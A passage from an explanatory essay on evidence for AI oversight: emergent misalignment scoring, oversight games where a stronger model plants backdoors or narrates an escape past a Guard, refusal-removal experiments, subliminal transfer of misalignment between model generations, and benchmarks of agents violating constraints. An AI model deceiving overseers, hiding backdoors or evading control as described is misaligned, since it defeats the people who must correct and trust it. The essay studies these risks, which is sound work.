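| Behavioural | A model does something at a certain rate in a certain setting | Monitoring, further study and disclosure |
| Functional | The behaviour reliably has a harmful effect in realistic conditions | A stronger case for restricting deployment or for regulation |
| Causal-mechanistic | A particular cause produces the behaviour, which changes when researchers intervene on that cause | Safety cases that have to hold in unfamiliar conditions |

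Research on how models refuse harmful requests provides one example of causal evidence. Researchers found a pattern in the activations of several models that seemed to control refusal. When they removed it, the models stopped refusing but kept about the same general abilities, so it is unlikely that the removal had simply damaged the models.

Gupta and colleagues also show how fragile behavioural results can be. In *emergent misalignment*, narrow training on something harmful makes a model misbehave much more widely. When the team scored one set of model outputs, the share that counted as misaligned ranged from 3.7% to 12.9%, depending on which AI judge they used and how they treated borderline scores. The same model could therefore pass or fail a test that allowed at most 5% misaligned outputs. They also trained a model on harmless data about unpopular aesthetic preferences, and 5.9% of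 its coherent answers counted as misaligned. Unusual training of any kind may therefore cause some of the misbehaviour that other studies attribute to harmful training.

Their 12 recommendations include stating the intended level of evidence in advance, checking AI judges against human ones, and testing other explanations before accepting the interesting one. By these standards, most passed proxy tests are behavioural evidence. A PGR of 0.97 with two particular models on one dataset is a good reason to study a method further, but relying on the method in unfamiliar conditions would require evidence about why it works. Even good causal evidence applies only to the models that researchers intervened on, since a more capable model might do the same thing by a different mechanism.

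One objection to strict standards is that waiting for strong evidence can be dangerous. People delayed regulation of tobacco and fossil fuels by demanding more evidence long after the harm was apparent. Gupta and colleagues answer that weak evidence can justify precautions, as long as nobody presents it as settled. This is a good answer when the evidence suggests danger. But a developer who wants to deploy a system needs evidence that it is safe, and in that case caution calls for stricter standards.

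### Extrapolating from a trend

Researchers can also measure how oversight changes as the capability gap grows and extend the trend beyond today's models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, using four games in which an overseer, the "Guard", plays against a usually stronger "Houdini". In Mafia, five villagers try to identify one hidden killer. In Debate, a judge chooses between two debaters. In Backdoor Code, the Guard inspects a program for hidden malicious behaviour. In Wargames, the Guard tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping, while another model narrates what happens.

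Engels and colleagues measure success by the chance that the Guard wins. They turn win rates into Elo ratings, the system that chess players use, in which

P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

Here G and H are the two players' ratings at the game. The Guard has a 50% chance if the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance if its rating is 400 points lower. The team compared each model's rating at a game with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two chatbots gave the better answer. They expect a model's skill at a game to stay flat until the model is capable enough to play, then rise in a straight line, and level off when extra intelligence no longer helps.

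The games differed in which side gained more from capability. In debates, more capable models were better judges but no better at misleading the judge, so oversight improved. In Backdoor Code, the attackers gained more than the inspectors, mainly because stronger models wrote more backdoors that worked. The working backdoors were no harder to spot.

The team used these trends to estimate how often oversight would succeed against a model with a general rating 400 points above that of the first trusted Guard. They allowed intermediate models to oversee one another in whatever number of steps gave the best result. The estimates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. Success rates generally fall as the rating gap grows. A judge who guesses in Debate is right half the time, so the Debate figure is less encouraging than it looks.

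The games leave out much of what could make real oversight harder. The models deceived on instruction, and a model trained to deceive might do it better. Describing an escape to a narrator is much easier than carrying one out. The backdoors only had to get past automated tests and the Guard, and people could often spot them. The debaters always argued against each other, whereas advanced systems might cooperate to fool the judge. The team also tested only single steps of oversight, so its estimates for several steps assume that an error in one doesn't affect the next.

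The estimates also assume that the fitted lines continue without levelling off. A trend among existing models can't reveal a change that appears only outside their range. Few-shot prompting, for instance, did poorly at most model sizes before it improved sharply. But if the games are easier than real oversight, a 10% success rate is still strong evidence against relying on this kind of oversight across such a gap.

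### Checking each generation against the last

Optimists reply that the gap can be crossed in steps. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Jan Leike of Anthropic argues that people only need to build a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and aligned enough to trust with it. Such a model would be a modest improvement on existing ones, and people could still read and understand its work. It could take on the harder problem of aligning superintelligence. Leike expects progress to be fairly continuous, so developers can adapt their safeguards a little with each model.

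Leike points to Anthropic's automated audits, in which one AI model tries to make another misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did much better than Sonnet 4, and Opus 4.5 did better still. Anthropic also found and removed a training dataset that had made Opus 4.5 suspect it was being tested, and the final model was less prone to this suspicion and less misaligned. Leike admits that developers are still working "on easy mode", because they can understand what their models produce. His team spent much of 2025 on tasks whose results are hard to judge and made little progress.

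Testing methods on each new generation of models could expose failures that more tests on today's models can't, because a slightly more capable model is a slightly better proxy for the target. If each generation exposed 2 of the 10 methods that fail later, the chance that a surviving method works would rise from 5 in 15 to 5 in 13, then 5 in 11. This requires the failures to appear gradually, while they are still harmless and people can recognise them. Cotra expects failures to appear roughly this way, but Soares doesn't.

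Small steps also help only if the overseer starts with an advantage. This example uses the Elo formula and assumes that each extra point of general capability raises a model's rating by one point, whether it plays Guard or Houdini. If a Guard has a 400-point advantage over an equally capable Houdini, it can oversee a model 800 points more capable in a single step 9% of the time. With four steps of 200 points, in which each approved model oversees the next, each step succeeds 76% of the time and all four succeed 33% of the time. If the Guard has no advantage at equal capability, dividing the gap into four steps lowers the success rate from 1% to 0.3%. To be 99% sure that all four steps succeed, a developer would need each one to succeed about 99.75% of the time.

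Burns and colleagues' experiments also suggest that small steps help only in some cases. Intermediate models helped mainly in chess, the only kind of task on which students recovered less of the performance gap when they were much stronger than their teachers.

AI companies have begun to propose rules that fit this approach. In November 2026, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Labs would need safeguards before each increase in capability, according to *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026). *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to improve future ones. Two weeks is long enough to run many automated audits, but probably too short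 to develop a test for a failure that nobody expected.

If agents help to train and assess their successors, the successive checks are not independent, and one generation may pass its errors to the next. Research on *subliminal learning* shows one way errors could pass between generations. In *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (2026), a model that preferred a particular animal paraphrased unrelated text, and researchers trained a second model on the paraphrases. When the animal was the dolphin, the second model's preference for it rose by 19 percentage points. It rose by 18 points even when the text contradicted the preference, so filtering the text by content would not have prevented the transfer.

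Limiting the older model to scoring the newer one's work may not stop it from passing on misalignment. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) found that misalignment passed from teacher to student even when the teacher only scored text the student had written. However, the evidence for subliminal learning so far comes from teachers and students built on the same model, and results for different models are mixed. A successor trained from scratch may therefore be at less risk.

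Errors can also carry over from one version of a test to the next. *Evolutionary Safety of Recursive Self-Improving AI* (2026) warns that if developers revise an evaluator using outputs it has already approved, its blind spots may grow with each round. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) argues that wherever errors can build up like this, information tied to the original goal has to come from outside. For a chain of AI agents, that information could come from research problems that people solved without the agents' help and kept out of the agents' training.

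Comparing a model with its predecessor can at least reveal when the new one is worse. *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) tested models from nine product families and their predecessors on the same 40 scenarios. The rate of misbehaviour fell in five families and rose in four, but only the increases for Grok (23 percentage points) and GPT (15) were clearly larger than chance. A developer who assumed that either of these new models was as safe as its predecessor would have been wrong, but running the test would have revealed the mistake.

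Such a test can't catch an error that it shares with the models. A reader of Leike's essay pointed out that human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes, and that research by copies of one model would lack this variety. The reader added that an agent makes small judgements throughout its work, such as what to plot and which patterns to mention, so people can't pick out the judgements and check only those.

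In *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* (2023), Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later worked on Burns and colleagues' paper, considered the plan to use weaker AI systems to align stronger ones. He thought it would work in many possible futures, but guessed that by default it would leave developers in a fairly ambiguous position. "Ambiguity could be fatal", he wrote, because developers would have to either gamble on deploying a superhuman system or hold it back without clear evidence that it was dangerous.
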